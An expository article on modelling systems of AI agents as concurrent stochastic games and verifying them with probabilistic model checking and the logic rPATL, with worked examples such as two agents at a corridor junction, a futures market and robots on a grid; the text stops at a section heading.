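# Concurrent Stochastic Games as a Model for Verifying Systems of AI Agents

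## Background: decisions under chance, simultaneous choices and model checking

A concurrent stochastic game is a mathematical model of several decision-makers who choose at the same moment, where chance also affects what happens next. Economists and biologists use stochastic games, and computer scientists use them in formal verification, which uses mathematics to establish whether a system meets a precisely written requirement. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) lists autonomous vehicles, robotic exploration and networked markets among the settings that call for such a model. In each, a program acts alongside others that it does not control, and the people who deploy it want to know how reliably it can reach its goal whatever the others do.

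A concurrent stochastic game combines two simpler models. A Markov decision process describes one decision-maker facing chance, and a matrix game describes two players who each choose once, at the same time. Both are small enough to work through by hand.

### One decision-maker and chance

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a finite set of states, one of them the starting state, a finite set of actions, and a transition function. The transition function gives, for each state and each action available there, the probability of each next state. Two lines are enough to write down a small MDP, in which a program has a message to send over an unreliable link:

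- waiting, *send*: delivered with probability 0.9, still waiting with probability 0.1
- waiting, *hold*: still waiting with probability 1

The program picks the action, and chance determines what happens next. A rule for picking actions is called a strategy, or a policy in machine learning. The strategy "always send" delivers the message within three steps with probability 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999, and "always hold" never delivers it.

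The 0.9 is the same whether the program has just started or has already failed five times. The probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and the action, not on the path that led there. This is called the Markov property. The modeller can still account for past events by recording them in the state. If the link gets worse after each failure, for example, the state can include the number of failures, though the model then has more states.

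*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the analysis program Storm, uses the children's board game Orchard as its example. The players work together to pick all the fruit from four trees before a raven arrives. Each turn they roll a die. Four faces each show a kind of fruit, and the players pick one of that kind if any is left. Another face moves the raven a step closer, and the last shows a basket, which lets the players choose which fruit to pick. That choice is the only real decision in the game. A state must record the fruit left on each tree, the raven's position and the current roll. The model leaves out who picked what, and in which order, because this doesn't affect what can happen next.

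The tutorial also has a smaller version, with apples and cherries only, two of each, and four equally likely rolls. Suppose two apples and one cherry remain, the raven is two steps away, and the die shows the basket. Taking an apple leaves one fruit of each kind, and from there the players win with probability 19/24, about 0.79. Taking the cherry leaves two apples and a winning probability of 20/27, about 0.74, since a roll of "cherry" is now useless. They should take an apple. One step earlier, before the roll, their chance of winning is the average over the four things the die can show:

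¼ · 19/24 (apple) + ¼ · 20/27 (cherry) + ¼ · 19/24 (basket, best pick) + ¼ · 13/36 (raven) = 145/216, about 0.67.

Every MDP calculation likewise takes a maximum over the decision-maker's options and an average over chance. Each state has one such equation, and solving them together gives the best achievable probability and a strategy that achieves it. The same method works when the aim is to collect rewards, which are numbers attached to states and actions, rather than to reach a target. Modellers often discount later rewards, which has the same effect as assuming that play may stop after any step.

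With discounted rewards, every MDP has an optimal strategy that never randomises and depends only on the current state, as Littman noted in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994). He also pointed out that the model is limited because it treats any other agent as part of the environment, with its behaviour fixed in advance. When the other agent can choose too, an optimal strategy may need to randomise.

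### Two players who choose at once

Rock-paper-scissors shows why. The table gives the result for the player who chooses the row. The opponent chooses the column and gets the negative of that number.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A table like this is a matrix game, and it is zero-sum because the two players' interests are exactly opposed. A player who always chooses rock loses every round to an opponent who has noticed. Any rule that fixes each move based on the moves so far has the same weakness, because an opponent who knows the rule can work out the next move and beat it.

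The way out is a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action and leaves the draw to the moment of play. An opponent may know the probabilities and still not know the move. To find good probabilities, call them *r*, *p* and *s* for rock, paper and scissors, and ask for an average result of at least *V* against each thing the opponent might do:

- against rock: *p* − *s* ≥ *V*
- against paper: *s* − *r* ≥ *V*
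- against scissors: *r* − *p* ≥ *V*

The left-hand sides add up to zero, so *V* cannot be above 0. It can equal 0 only if the three probabilities are equal, so each must be 1/3. An opponent who also randomises does no better, because the result is an average of these three cases. For larger tables, a standard technique called linear programming finds the highest *V* that the constraints allow.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this always works out. His minimax theorem, in the form that Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022) give in *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making*, concerns any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. For each such game there is a number, the value, with two properties. One player has a mixed strategy that secures at least the value on average, whatever the opponent does, and the opponent has a mixed strategy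 that concedes no more than the value, whatever the player does. In symbols, with *x* and *y* for the two mixed strategies and *u* for the player's average result,

max over *x* of min over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*) = min over *y* of max over *x* of *u*(*x*, *y*).

The equality fails in rock-paper-scissors if players cannot randomise. A player who must commit to a known move can guarantee only −1, while an opponent who must do the same cannot keep the player's payoff below 1. With mixed strategies, both values are 0. A player therefore loses nothing by announcing an optimal mixed strategy in advance, provided the move drawn from it stays secret.

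The value is a cautious standard. Against an opponent who always plays rock, the equal mix still averages 0, while paper would win every round. As Littman described it, a strategy that can force a draw with any opponent ranks above one that wins heavily against some and loses heavily to others. Someone who must vouch for a system before knowing which opponents it will face has good reason to give up larger wins against weak opponents for that guarantee.

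### Checking a model exhaustively

Model checking is an automatic method for checking whether a model meets a requirement. The user describes the model and writes the requirement as a formula, usually in a temporal logic, a language with operators for notions such as "eventually" and "always". A program then builds the states the model can reach and determines whether the formula holds, taking every possible course of events into account. Probabilistic model checking does this for models that include chance. It can answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the probability of failure is below one in a thousand, or compute that probability.

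For the full game of Orchard, Storm builds a model with about 22,500 states and computes a maximum winning probability of 0.6314. It solves the equations to a chosen precision, without playing any games. A game lasts between 20.88 and 22.34 rounds on average, depending on how the players use the basket.

Testing by simulation would mean playing Orchard many thousands of times and counting the wins. Statistical model checking is a form of simulation in which the program generates random runs until it has enough statistical evidence for an answer. *AS2FM* (2025), a paper on checking robot software, notes that simulation can handle larger systems than exhaustive search can, but may miss rare cases. For example, if a fault occurs in one run in a million, ten thousand runs will miss it about 99% of the time.

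Another weakness of simulation, which matters more with several agents, is that someone must specify how decisions are made before the simulator can run. Simulating ten thousand games of Orchard with a poor rule for using the basket shows how well that rule performs, but reveals little about the best rule. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, therefore find statistical methods particularly well suited to models that involve chance but no choices.

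Exhaustive checking becomes harder as models grow, because the number of states tends to multiply with each added component. Compact ways of storing states have made much larger models feasible, and the same survey mentions models of the Bluetooth protocol with more than ten billion states. Checking particular models also does not prove a general theorem. In 2005 McIver and Morgan conjectured which starting configurations are worst for a randomised algorithm that a network uses to recover from faults. Model checking supported the conjecture, but a proof took over ten more years.

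Even a search that covers every state can also give a wrong answer if the transition function contains a wrong probability. Volk and colleagues reran Orchard assuming that the probability of each face of the die is between 5/36 and 7/36, instead of exactly 1/6. If every roll has the least favourable probabilities in that range, the best winning probability falls from 0.63 to 0.43.

### What an agent can bring about

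A strategic property describes what an agent can make happen when others are choosing too, unlike a requirement such as "the message eventually arrives", which only describes what happens. He and Parker give the example of a drone that can reach its target safely with probability at least 95%, regardless of what other aircraft do. This means that *there is* a strategy for the drone such that, *for every* strategy of the other aircraft, the probability of a safe arrival is at least 95%.

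The order of the two phrases matters. If "for every" came first, the claim would be much weaker, because the drone could tailor its strategy to what the other aircraft were going to do. That is of little use to someone who has to program the drone in advance. If safe arrival were also required under every strategy of the drone, the claim would fail, because under some of them the drone would fly into a wall.

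*Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2007) illustrates the difference with a small game. In each round, one player throws a snowball at either the left or the right window of a house, while the other stands behind one of the two. If the windows match, the thrower wins; otherwise they play again. For every fixed way of choosing where to stand, some sequence of throws scores a hit. But no single deterministic rule for throwing works against every opponent, because an opponent who knows the rule can always stand at the other window. If the thrower instead chooses by tossing a fair coin, each round ends in a hit with probability 1/2 wherever the other player stands. The chance of avoiding a hit for *n* rounds is then 1/2ⁿ, so the thrower eventually scores a hit with probability 1.

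The "for every" is also the hardest part to check by ordinary testing, as Littman's 1994 experiment illustrates. He trained four players for a million steps each on a toy version of soccer, in which two players on a four-by-five grid simultaneously choose to move in one of four directions or stand still. Two of the four used Q-learning, a standard method for MDPs that looks for deterministic strategies. The other two used Littman's variant, minimax-Q, which solves a matrix game in each state and can therefore learn to randomise. Against an opponent that moved at random, all four won more than 99% of their games. Against a competent hand-written program, one Q-learning player had the best result, winning 76% of its games, and the other had the worst, winning 26%.

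Then Littman froze the four strategies and trained a new challenger against each. Both Q-learning players won 0% of their games, because every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence and the challengers had found it. The minimax-Q players won 35% and 37.5%. In theory they should have broken even, and Littman attributed the shortfall to training that had not yet converged. One of the Q-learning players had already done badly against the hand-written program, but the other had done well, and its earlier scores gave no sign of this weakness.

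In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman reports an objection to freezing a strategy after training: an agent that keeps learning could correct an exploitable habit, and so might not need to randomise at all. He grants that separating training from testing is awkward, but still thinks it reasonable to want a finished strategy that is hard to exploit. People working on verification generally take the same view, since a guarantee has to be about a definite strategy or rule of behaviour.

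Strategic properties can also describe agents that are not directly opposed. A group of agents may coordinate their choices to achieve a common aim. When agents have aims that are different but not directly opposed, the natural question is which strategies form a Nash equilibrium, where no agent would gain by changing only its own strategy.

### From Shapley to verification tools

In *Stochastic Games*, Shapley (1953) let the players' choices in a matrix game determine both an immediate reward and the probabilities of the next game they would face. He proved that, with two opposed players and discounted rewards, such a game has a value and both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state, as Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019) summarise in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*. MDPs, today the more familiar model, date from 1957. Littman, who brought stochastic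 games into machine learning in 1994 under the name Markov games, thought he was generalising MDPs, and later remarked that MDPs are a restriction of Shapley's model. In the 1980s, verification researchers began to compute the probability that a randomised program behaves correctly, and in 1998 de Alfaro and his co-authors published algorithms for deciding when a player in a concurrent game can reach a target with certainty or near-certainty. Practical tools came later, and Parker (2023), in *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking*, traces the growth of PRISM-games, the main program for checking stochastic games, over roughly a decade. The verification framework began with games in which the players take turns, and researchers later extended it to simultaneous choices and to agents whose goals differ without being opposed.

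## The model: simultaneous choices with probabilistic outcomes

Verification researchers kept the core of Shapley's model and added what they need to describe software, such as labels for states and an explicit way for an agent to do nothing. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems*, define a concurrent stochastic game (CSG) by six components:

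- players: a finite set, numbered 1 to *n*
- states: a finite set, with one or more marked as initial
- actions: a finite set for each player, plus an idle action written ⊥
- availability: a rule that lists the actions open to each player in each state (a player with none must idle)
- transition function: a rule δ that gives, for each state *s* and each joint action (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ), the probability of each next state *s*′
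- labels: words such as "goal" or "crash", attached to the states where they apply

Play starts in an initial state. Each player picks an available action, the game moves at random to a next state with the probabilities that δ gives for their joint action, and the players pick again.

In a system of AI agents, a player is anything whose choices the modeller does not want to predict. A player is usually one agent, but it can also be a person, an attacker or a market. One program can also count as several players. For example, Kwiatkowska and colleagues modelled a user of three service providers as three players, one for each provider, so that the user could deal with all three at once.

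For two delivery robots, a state might record their positions and battery levels. Actions are the commands an agent can issue, and the state determines which of them are available. For example, a robot at the edge of its grid cannot move past it, and a radio with an empty battery cannot transmit.

The transition function covers everything that happens between the commands and their result. It depends on the joint action, so one agent's command can change the effect of another's. For example, in a model of three users who share a radio channel, a transmission succeeds with probability 0.95 if one user transmits, 0.75 if two do and 0.5 if all three do.

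Labels are used to state requirements such as "reach the goal without a crash". The modeller can also attach rewards to states and joint actions to count steps, energy or money. Rewards too can depend on what every agent does. In a model of two mobile phones, for example, the reward for raising one phone's signal power depends on the other phone's setting, because their signals interfere.

The components fix what the agents can do and leave open what they will do. That is the job of the strategies. A strategy gives a player's probabilities over its available actions after every possible history, and the history includes the earlier actions of all players. A program that follows a fixed rule has a strategy in this sense, and so does one that tosses coins or adapts to its opponents. Once every player has a strategy, only chance remains, and the probability of a particular course of events is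 a product with one factor for each step:

σ₁(*a*₁) · … · σₙ(*a*ₙ) · δ(*s*, (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ))(*s*′)

Here σᵢ(*a*ᵢ) is the probability that player *i* chooses action *a*ᵢ, given the history so far. Multiplying these probabilities assumes that the players randomise independently, so knowing the action one player has drawn does not help predict another's.

Several simpler models are special cases of concurrent stochastic games. If exactly one player has a choice in each state, the game is turn-based. If it is the same player in every state, the game is an MDP. If no player has a choice in any state, it is a Markov chain, in which chance alone determines the next state. If every joint action leads to a single certain next state, the game is deterministic. *Randomness for Free* (2010) notes that concurrent games are strictly more general than turn-based ones. However, optimal play in concurrent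 games may require randomising, and the calculations take longer, so a modeller needs a reason to use them instead of turn-based games.

### Two corridors

A small example shows how much can depend on simultaneity. Agent 1 must pass through either the left or the right corridor, while agent 2 also picks one. The game has three states: the junction, "arrived" and "crashed". Both agents have two actions at the junction and idle in the other two states. The transition function fits in a table:

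| | Agent 2 goes left | Agent 2 goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 goes left** | crash 0.5, choose again 0.5 | arrive 0.9, crash 0.1 |
| **Agent 1 goes right** | arrive 0.9, crash 0.1 | crash 0.5, choose again 0.5 |

If both agents choose by tossing fair coins, the probability that they both go left and get another try is ½ · ½ · 0.5 = 0.125. On that second try, the probability that agent 1 goes left, agent 2 goes right, and they reach agent 1's goal is ½ · ½ · 0.9 = 0.225. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the two, about 0.028.

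To find what agent 1 can guarantee, assume that agent 2 does its best to prevent the arrival. Call the value of the game *v*. If agent 1 tosses a fair coin, then whichever corridor agent 2 takes, the two match half the time and differ half the time. A match leaves agent 1 with a chance of 0.5*v*, because it survives with probability 0.5 and then faces the same game again. A difference gives it 0.9. Therefore

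*v* = (0.5*v* + 0.9)/2, which gives *v* = 0.6.

Agent 1 cannot secure more, because agent 2 can toss a coin too and hold it to 0.6 whatever it does.

If agent 2 sees agent 1's choice before making its own, it chooses the same corridor every time. Each round then ends in a crash with probability 0.5, and agent 1 never arrives, so the value is 0. If agent 1 sees agent 2's choice instead, it takes the other corridor and arrives with probability 0.9. The three versions differ only in the order of the choices.

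The case for modelling AI agents as a concurrent stochastic game depends on four premises about how the agents interact. Each premise rules out some simpler model, and each can be disputed.

### Agents choose without seeing each other's current choice

In this model, two agents' choices count as simultaneous if neither agent can react to what the other is doing in the current step, even if they act some time apart. This is true of robots that send motor commands at a junction and of bidders who submit sealed bids.

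A turn-based model requires the modeller to choose who moves first, and in the corridor example that choice determines whether the value is 0 or 0.9. In a zero-sum game, a player can guarantee no more by moving first than by moving simultaneously, and no less by moving second. The two turn orders therefore give lower and upper bounds on the value of the concurrent game. When the bounds are equal, simultaneity doesn't affect the value and the simpler turn-based model is enough. In the corridor example, the bounds are too far apart to help someone decide whether agent 1 is safe to deploy.

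In a turn-based model, the second player may learn both the first player's choice and its random outcome. Santos (2020), in *Automatic Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Zero-sum and Equilibria Properties*, models two robots that cross a small grid from opposite corners and sometimes stray from their intended direction. When they take turns, the second robot knows where the first ended up before it moves. When they move at the same time, each has to allow for the other's choice and for the chance that the other strays.

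Concurrent games are not mathematically necessary, because a turn-based game can represent simultaneous choices by hiding the first move. *ATLsc with partial observation* (2015) proves that any concurrent game in the class it studies has an equivalent turn-based game, in which the players move in a fixed order and cannot tell the intermediate states apart. Agent 1 would choose a corridor, agent 2 would choose without knowing which, and the value would again be 0.6. But the converted game has hidden information, which the standard methods for turn-based games don't handle, and Parker noted in 2023 that there was still little verification research on partially observable stochastic games. A concurrent game hides only the current choice, so it avoids most of that difficulty.

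Partial leaks of information are a more practical worry. Suppose that in one round out of five, agent 2 sees agent 1's choice early enough to match it. The modeller can account for this by changing the transition function so that, when the agents pick different corridors, there is a 0.2 probability that the round plays out as if they had matched. The equation becomes *v* = (0.5*v* + 0.72 + 0.1*v*)/2, and the value falls from 0.6 to about 0.51. A model that omits the leak would therefore overstate what agent 1 can guarantee.

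Some agents take turns. Parker's examples are systems in which a human and a robot share control, and software that adapts to its environment. A concurrent game can also model turn-taking, because the modeller can allow only one player to act in any state.

### Chance has known probabilities

Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, trace the randomness in models of autonomous systems to noisy sensors, unreliable communication, faulty hardware and the presence of humans. They also point out that some systems randomise on purpose. In the Aloha network protocol, a user whose message collides with another waits a random number of time slots before resending it. The user picks 0 or 1 slots after the first collision, 0 to 3 after the second, and so on, doubling the range each time up to a limit. The designers chose these probabilities, so the modeller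 knows them exactly.

Without probabilities, each joint action in the corridor game would need one certain outcome. When the corridors differ, arrival seems the natural choice for agent 1 because it has probability 0.9. The outcome of a match is harder to choose. If a match always leads to another try, agent 1 can keep tossing its coin and arrive with probability 1, but if it always leads to a crash, agent 1 can guarantee only 0.5. Neither figure is close to the original game's 0.6, and the simplified model gives the modeller no basis for choosing between them.

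The alternative is to keep both outcomes and ask only what is possible. We can then conclude only that agent 1 might arrive and might crash, which would be true even if the crash probability were one in a million.

Many of the probabilities in such models are guesses, even though the answers computed from them can be exact. In one robot model, Kwiatkowska and colleagues assumed, without measuring any robot, that an obstacle deflects a robot with probability 0.25. Human behavior is even harder to assign probabilities to, because a person walking through a warehouse may have no stable frequency of turning left.

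One remedy is to model the doubtful factor as a player. A guarantee against that player holds however the factor behaves, including in ways that no fixed probability describes, but it may be very pessimistic. Kwiatkowska and colleagues modelled a financial market both as an opponent that decides when to exclude an investor and as a random process that excludes each investor with probability 0.1 or 0.5. As a compromise, a modeller can give a range for each probability, as Volk and colleagues did with the die in Orchard.

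### Decisions repeat and change the situation

If the corridors were a matrix game, with only one round, agent 1 could guarantee a 0.45 probability of reaching its goal, since it would not reach the goal after a match even if it survived. The remaining 0.15 comes from later rounds.

A large enough matrix can also represent repeated play. Santos explains that one can combine the choices at different stages into single actions and list the payoffs for every combination, but considers matrices poorly suited to games with millions of stages and actions. In the corridor example, a plan for ten rounds is a list of ten lefts and rights, so each agent has 1,024 plans and the matrix has over a million entries. The stochastic game needs only the two-by-two table above, because every round starts from the same state.

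In most systems the situation changes from one round to the next, and the model uses states to keep track of it. A radio user who transmits now has less energy for later, and an investor who waits may find that prices have dropped. Each agent therefore has to weigh the immediate result of its choice against the position it will be in afterwards.

The number of states grows quickly, which limits what the model can cover. In the 2020 paper, two robots on a four-by-four grid give a game with 226 states, while a 24-by-24 grid gives 330,626 states and about 23 million transitions. A modeller would have to simplify a real building to make it fit, and a guarantee about the simplified building applies to the real one only if the modeller left out nothing important.

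The model covers agents that learn within one play of the game, because a strategy may depend on the whole history. A guarantee against every strategy therefore holds against opponents that learn as they play. Changes to the game itself are harder to handle, because the definition fixes the players and their actions in advance. If an agent can acquire a new tool or start a copy of itself, the modeller has to include that possibility from the beginning.

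### Agents have separate goals

An MDP has only one decision-maker, so to model two agents as an MDP, a modeller usually assumes how one of them behaves. Suppose agent 2 has gone left in 70% of past rounds, and the modeller assumes it will continue to do so. Agent 1's best strategy is then to go right every time, and its chance of arriving solves *v* = 0.7 · 0.9 + 0.3 · 0.5*v*, which gives about 0.74. This is higher than 0.6, but if agent 2 starts going right every time, agent 1 never arrives. A Markov chain fixes the behaviour of both agents, so it can only describe how a given pair of programs performs.

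The other way is to let a single controller choose for both agents. It would send them into different corridors, and agent 1 would arrive with probability 0.9. This model is right if one operator runs both agents and can coordinate them. If agent 2 belongs to someone else, the 0.9 probability depends on cooperation that isn't guaranteed. In a concurrent game, the modeller can choose which agents to treat as a coalition and which to treat as independent.

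Guarantees that assume the other agents are hostile can be too pessimistic, because agents in a warehouse or on a road are rarely trying to cause a crash. In the robot study, two robots start in opposite corners of a square grid, and each heads for the other's starting corner. If the second robot does all it can to stop the first, the first can still reach its goal without a crash with probability 0.9116 on a five-by-five grid, 0.9392 on a ten-by-ten grid and 0.9581 on a twenty-by-twenty grid. If both robots instead want to reach their goals and play the Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff, each arrives with probability 1 on all grids of at least four by four, because they have unlimited time to avoid each other.

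To compute a guarantee, the modeller needs to specify only the goal of the agent in question, because the guarantee holds whatever the other agents want. An equilibrium depends on every agent's goals, and it predicts their behaviour only if they pursue those goals competently and expect the same equilibrium. An operator who knows little about the other agents therefore has to rely on the guarantee, even though it is the lower figure.

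### Systems modelled both ways

The corridor game exaggerates the effect of simultaneity because its outcome depends entirely on guessing right. *Automated Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman et al., 2018) looks for the effect in more realistic systems by building turn-based and concurrent models of them and comparing the results.

The first case is a futures market game that McIver and Morgan devised. As PRISM's website describes it, an investor may reserve a fixed number of shares on the first day of any month, receives them a month later and can then sell them at the market price. The market, as the opposing player, tries to keep the investor's return low. It can bar the investor from investing, but not in the first month or in two consecutive months. The published PRISM code sets the remaining rules. The shares start at a value of 5 on a scale from 0 to 10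 and move up or down by one each month. The probability of a rise starts at 1/2 and tends to increase when the shares are cheap and decrease when they are expensive. A ceiling on the value starts at 10 and drops by one with probability 1/2 each month. The investor has to decide how long to wait for a better price.

In the turn-based version, the market sees whether the investor has reserved shares before deciding whether to bar the investor. The investor did no better when the two decisions were simultaneous. According to the paper, this is because both players have the same information, so the market can work out when investing is optimal without seeing the investor's choice. The investor therefore has a deterministic strategy as good as any randomised one, whereas agent 1 in the corridors does not.

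A second investor changes this, because both investors' profits fall if they cash in their shares in the same month. In the turn-based version, the investors decide one after the other, in an order that the market picks, and then the market decides whom to bar. In the concurrent version, all three decide at once. Over three months, the first investor can guarantee an expected profit of 3.75 in the turn-based game and about 4.33 in the concurrent one, 15% more, even if the second investor and the market work together against it.

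The strategies explain the difference. In the turn-based game, the first investor should invest immediately, while the market cannot yet bar anyone. Under the published rules, shares reserved then are worth 5 on average a month later. The value of the turn-based game is only 3.75, presumably because the rival sees the move and copies it. In the concurrent game, the rival has to choose without seeing the move. The first investor's optimal strategy is to invest in the first month with probability about 0.495. If it has not done so, in the second month it invests for certain if the rival has already cashed in. Otherwise it invests with probability 0.965 if the shares went up and 0.954 if they went down. In the third month, the last, it always invests.

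Two further comparisons support this explanation. When the second investor helps the first to maximise its profit, the turn-based and concurrent results are the same, because the second only has to avoid investing at the same time as the first. When the two maximise their combined profit, the concurrent result is higher, given enough months, because the market can infer that one of them should invest now but not which one, and so may bar the wrong one.

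The 2020 paper reports the same figures of 3.75 and 4.33 from a version of the model with three players instead of five. These figures still depend on the turn order the authors chose. If the first investor could see the other decisions each month before making its own, it could guarantee at least 4.33. The turn-based model would then either be correct or err in the other direction.

The second comparison concerns the user and the three service providers. The providers share a trust score for the user, which drops when the user fails to pay. They use it to decide whether to accept a request and how much to charge. In an earlier turn-based model, the user could not approach another provider until the request, the provider's answer, the payment and the trust update were all complete. In the concurrent model, the user can approach several providers at once and obtain services from all of them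 before they have warned each other. The paper reports the results only as plots, without numerical values. They show that the user gets away with more unpaid services in the concurrent model, and that a harsher penalty for not paying reduces the number of unpaid services.

The turn-based model gave the investor too low a guarantee, which is an error on the safe side. Its error for the providers was dangerous, because it forbade overlapping requests and so left out a way of cheating them. Forbidding overlap is a different flaw from letting one player see another's choice, but a modeller who imposes turns on a system that lacks them can introduce either.

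The 2018 paper includes two more games but gives no turn-based figures for them, on the grounds that simultaneous choice is essential. In one, a defender picks which of several detection libraries to run while an attacker picks an attack, and each library detects only some of the attacks. In the other, a radio user picks a channel while an attacker picks one to jam. As in the corridors, moving second would give the attacker an advantage, because the attacker could choose an attack that the library misses or jam the channel in use. A turn-based version of either game would mostly measure that advantage.

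## Stating what an agent or coalition can guarantee

The investor's 4.33 and the robot's 0.9116 are both values that one player can guarantee against all the others. For a program to compute such values, the modeller has to write the question in a language with an exact meaning. For stochastic games, that language is usually rPATL (probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic with rewards). Chen, Forejt and colleagues introduced it for turn-based games in *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems* (2012), and Kwiatkowska and colleagues later extended it to concurrent games.

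Most of its parts are older. The notation for coalitions comes from alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), a logic for games and multi-agent systems. The probability thresholds come from PCTL, a logic for models with chance, and the rewards come from the property language of the model checker PRISM. PATL had already combined coalitions and probabilities in 2007, but without rewards.

### Temporal operators, thresholds and rewards

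The simplest formulas are the labels on states, such as "goal" or "crash", which the modeller can combine with "not" (¬) and "and". Temporal operators turn these into conditions on a path, meaning one complete course of play:

- X φ ("next"): φ holds in the next state
- φ₁ U φ₂ ("until"): the path reaches a state where φ₂ holds, and φ₁ holds in every state before that
- F φ ("eventually"): the path reaches a state where φ holds
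- G φ ("always"): φ holds in every state of the path

A step bound adds a time limit. For example, F≤10 goal means the path reaches a goal state within ten steps, and G≤10 ¬crash means no crash happens during those steps.

Each path either meets such a condition or doesn't, and the operator P compares the probability of meeting it with a threshold. For example, P≥0.95[F goal] means that play reaches a goal state with probability at least 0.95. The grammar doesn't need a separate symbol for "always", because staying safe forever with probability at least 0.99 is the same as becoming unsafe at some point with probability at most 0.01.

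The operator R does the same for expected rewards. It can refer to the reward at step *k*, the total over the first *k* steps, or the total collected before play reaches some target. The last total is ambiguous if play may never reach the target, so Chen and colleagues offer three conventions. In the corridor game, suppose each round at the junction counts as one unit of reward, the target is "arrived", and both agents toss fair coins. Agent 1 then crashes with probability 0.4 and never arrives.

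- If a path that misses the target counts as infinite, the expected total is infinite.
- If such a path keeps what it has collected, the expected total is 4/3.
- If such a path counts as zero, the expected total is 0.8.

The infinite convention suits completion times, because an algorithm that may never finish should not count as fast. Keeping the total suits energy use, because a device uses energy whether or not it succeeds. The zero convention suits rewards that the designer gives only for finished work.

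The zero convention can also make memory necessary. In one example, a player earns one unit per step and can stop at any time. Each time it continues, it loses everything with probability 0.1. A strategy that ignores the running total can earn at most 25/9 on average, about 2.8. Continuing until the total is 9 and then stopping earns an average of 9 · 0.9⁸, about 3.9. This is one reason the definition of a strategy lets choices depend on the whole history.

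### The coalition operator and the order of the quantifiers

In a game, a path condition has no probability until every player has a strategy. The coalition operator ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ settles which strategies to consider. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩P≥*q*[ψ] is true in a state if

there is a strategy σ₁ for C such that, for every strategy σ₂ of the other players, the probability of ψ under σ₁ and σ₂ is at least *q*.

Writing Pmax=? instead of a threshold asks for the highest probability that C can guarantee, or approach as closely as it likes. In the corridor game, the answer for "F arrived" depends on who is in the coalition:

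| Coalition | Who tries to bring about agent 1's arrival | Pmax=? |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩ | nobody | 0 |
| ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ | agent 1, against agent 2 | 0.6 |
| ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ | both agents | 0.9 |

The empty coalition can guarantee only what holds however the players behave, while the full coalition can guarantee the best outcome they could achieve together.

Swapping the quantifiers can weaken the claim, as in the drone example, because C can then choose a different strategy for each opposing strategy. If the agents in the corridor game could only use deterministic strategies, the swap would raise agent 1's value from 0 to 0.9, because agent 1 could plan around a known sequence of corridors. When they can randomise, both orders give 0.6. Kwiatkowska and colleagues rely on a theorem that the two orders give the same value for every zero-sum property in the logic, provided that each side acts as a single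 player.

The highest probability that C can guarantee is therefore also the lowest to which the other players can limit C, so the owner of a system and someone planning to attack it would calculate the same number.

### Five requirements for two robots

Kwiatkowska and colleagues illustrate the logic with two robots that move at the same time on a grid, each heading for its own goal. The last three formulas below are theirs, and the first two are simpler formulas of the same kind.

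| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Safety: robot 1 can avoid a crash forever with probability at least 0.99 | ⟨⟨rbt₁⟩⟩P≥0.99[G ¬crash] |
| Goal without a crash: robot 1 can reach its goal, with no crash on the way, with probability at least 0.95 | ⟨⟨rbt₁⟩⟩P≥0.95[¬crash U goal₁] |
| Deadline: what is the highest probability with which robot 1 can guarantee doing so within 10 steps? | ⟨⟨rbt₁⟩⟩Pmax=?[¬crash U≤10 goal₁] |
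| Budget: robot 2 can keep its expected number of crashes before reaching its goal to at most 1.5 | ⟨⟨rbt₂⟩⟩R≤1.5[F goal₂], with a reward of 1 for each crash |
| Nested: with what probability can robot 1 bring about a state where robot 2 can make its own expected time to its goal at least 10 steps? | ⟨⟨rbt₁⟩⟩Pmax=?[F ⟨⟨rbt₂⟩⟩R≥10[F goal₂]], with a reward of 1 for each step |

Small differences between formulas change what a robot must guarantee. The robot may be able to satisfy the safety formula by standing in a corner forever. The second formula requires it to arrive but allows a crash afterwards.

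The budget formula limits only an average, so Robot 2 would meet it with no crashes in 95% of runs and 30 crashes in each of the rest. Chen and colleagues add a version of "until" that caps the reward accumulated in each run. One can then require that a coalition succeed with probability above 0.9 while using no more than 100 units of energy.

By Kwiatkowska and colleagues' definition, the inner part of the nested formula means that robot 2 has a strategy that makes its expected time to its goal at least 10 steps. Robot 2 could do this by deliberately delaying. Their paraphrase, a state where robot 2's expected time to its goal is at least 10 steps, omits that robot 2 chooses the strategy. To check whether robot 1 can delay robot 2, the modeller should put robot 1 in the inner coalition instead of robot 2.

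Even the PRISM-games manual contains a mistake of this kind. PRISM's *Property Specification* describes a query with Pmin=? as the maximum probability that two players can guarantee, but Pmin means that the two players are trying to minimize the probability. A model checker evaluates the formula it is given, so if the formula mistranslates the intended question, the result is correct for the formula but does not answer that question.

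Nesting is useful for describing recovery from a bad situation. Chen and colleagues modelled three to five sensors that have to agree on the best of three targets. Starting from states where every sensor prefers the worst target, they asked how likely a coalition of working sensors was to reach a "good" state within *n* steps, whatever the faulty ones did. They first defined a good state as one from which the coalition can make all the sensors pick the best target within ten steps, with probability above 0.9. Larger coalitions recovered faster under this definition. They also tried defining it as a state from which the coalition can bring about agreement on a small energy budget, and a single sensor did better than any larger group. The budget covers only the coalition's own energy use, and a larger coalition has more sensors using energy, which may explain part of this result.

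### Guarantees without a theory of other agents

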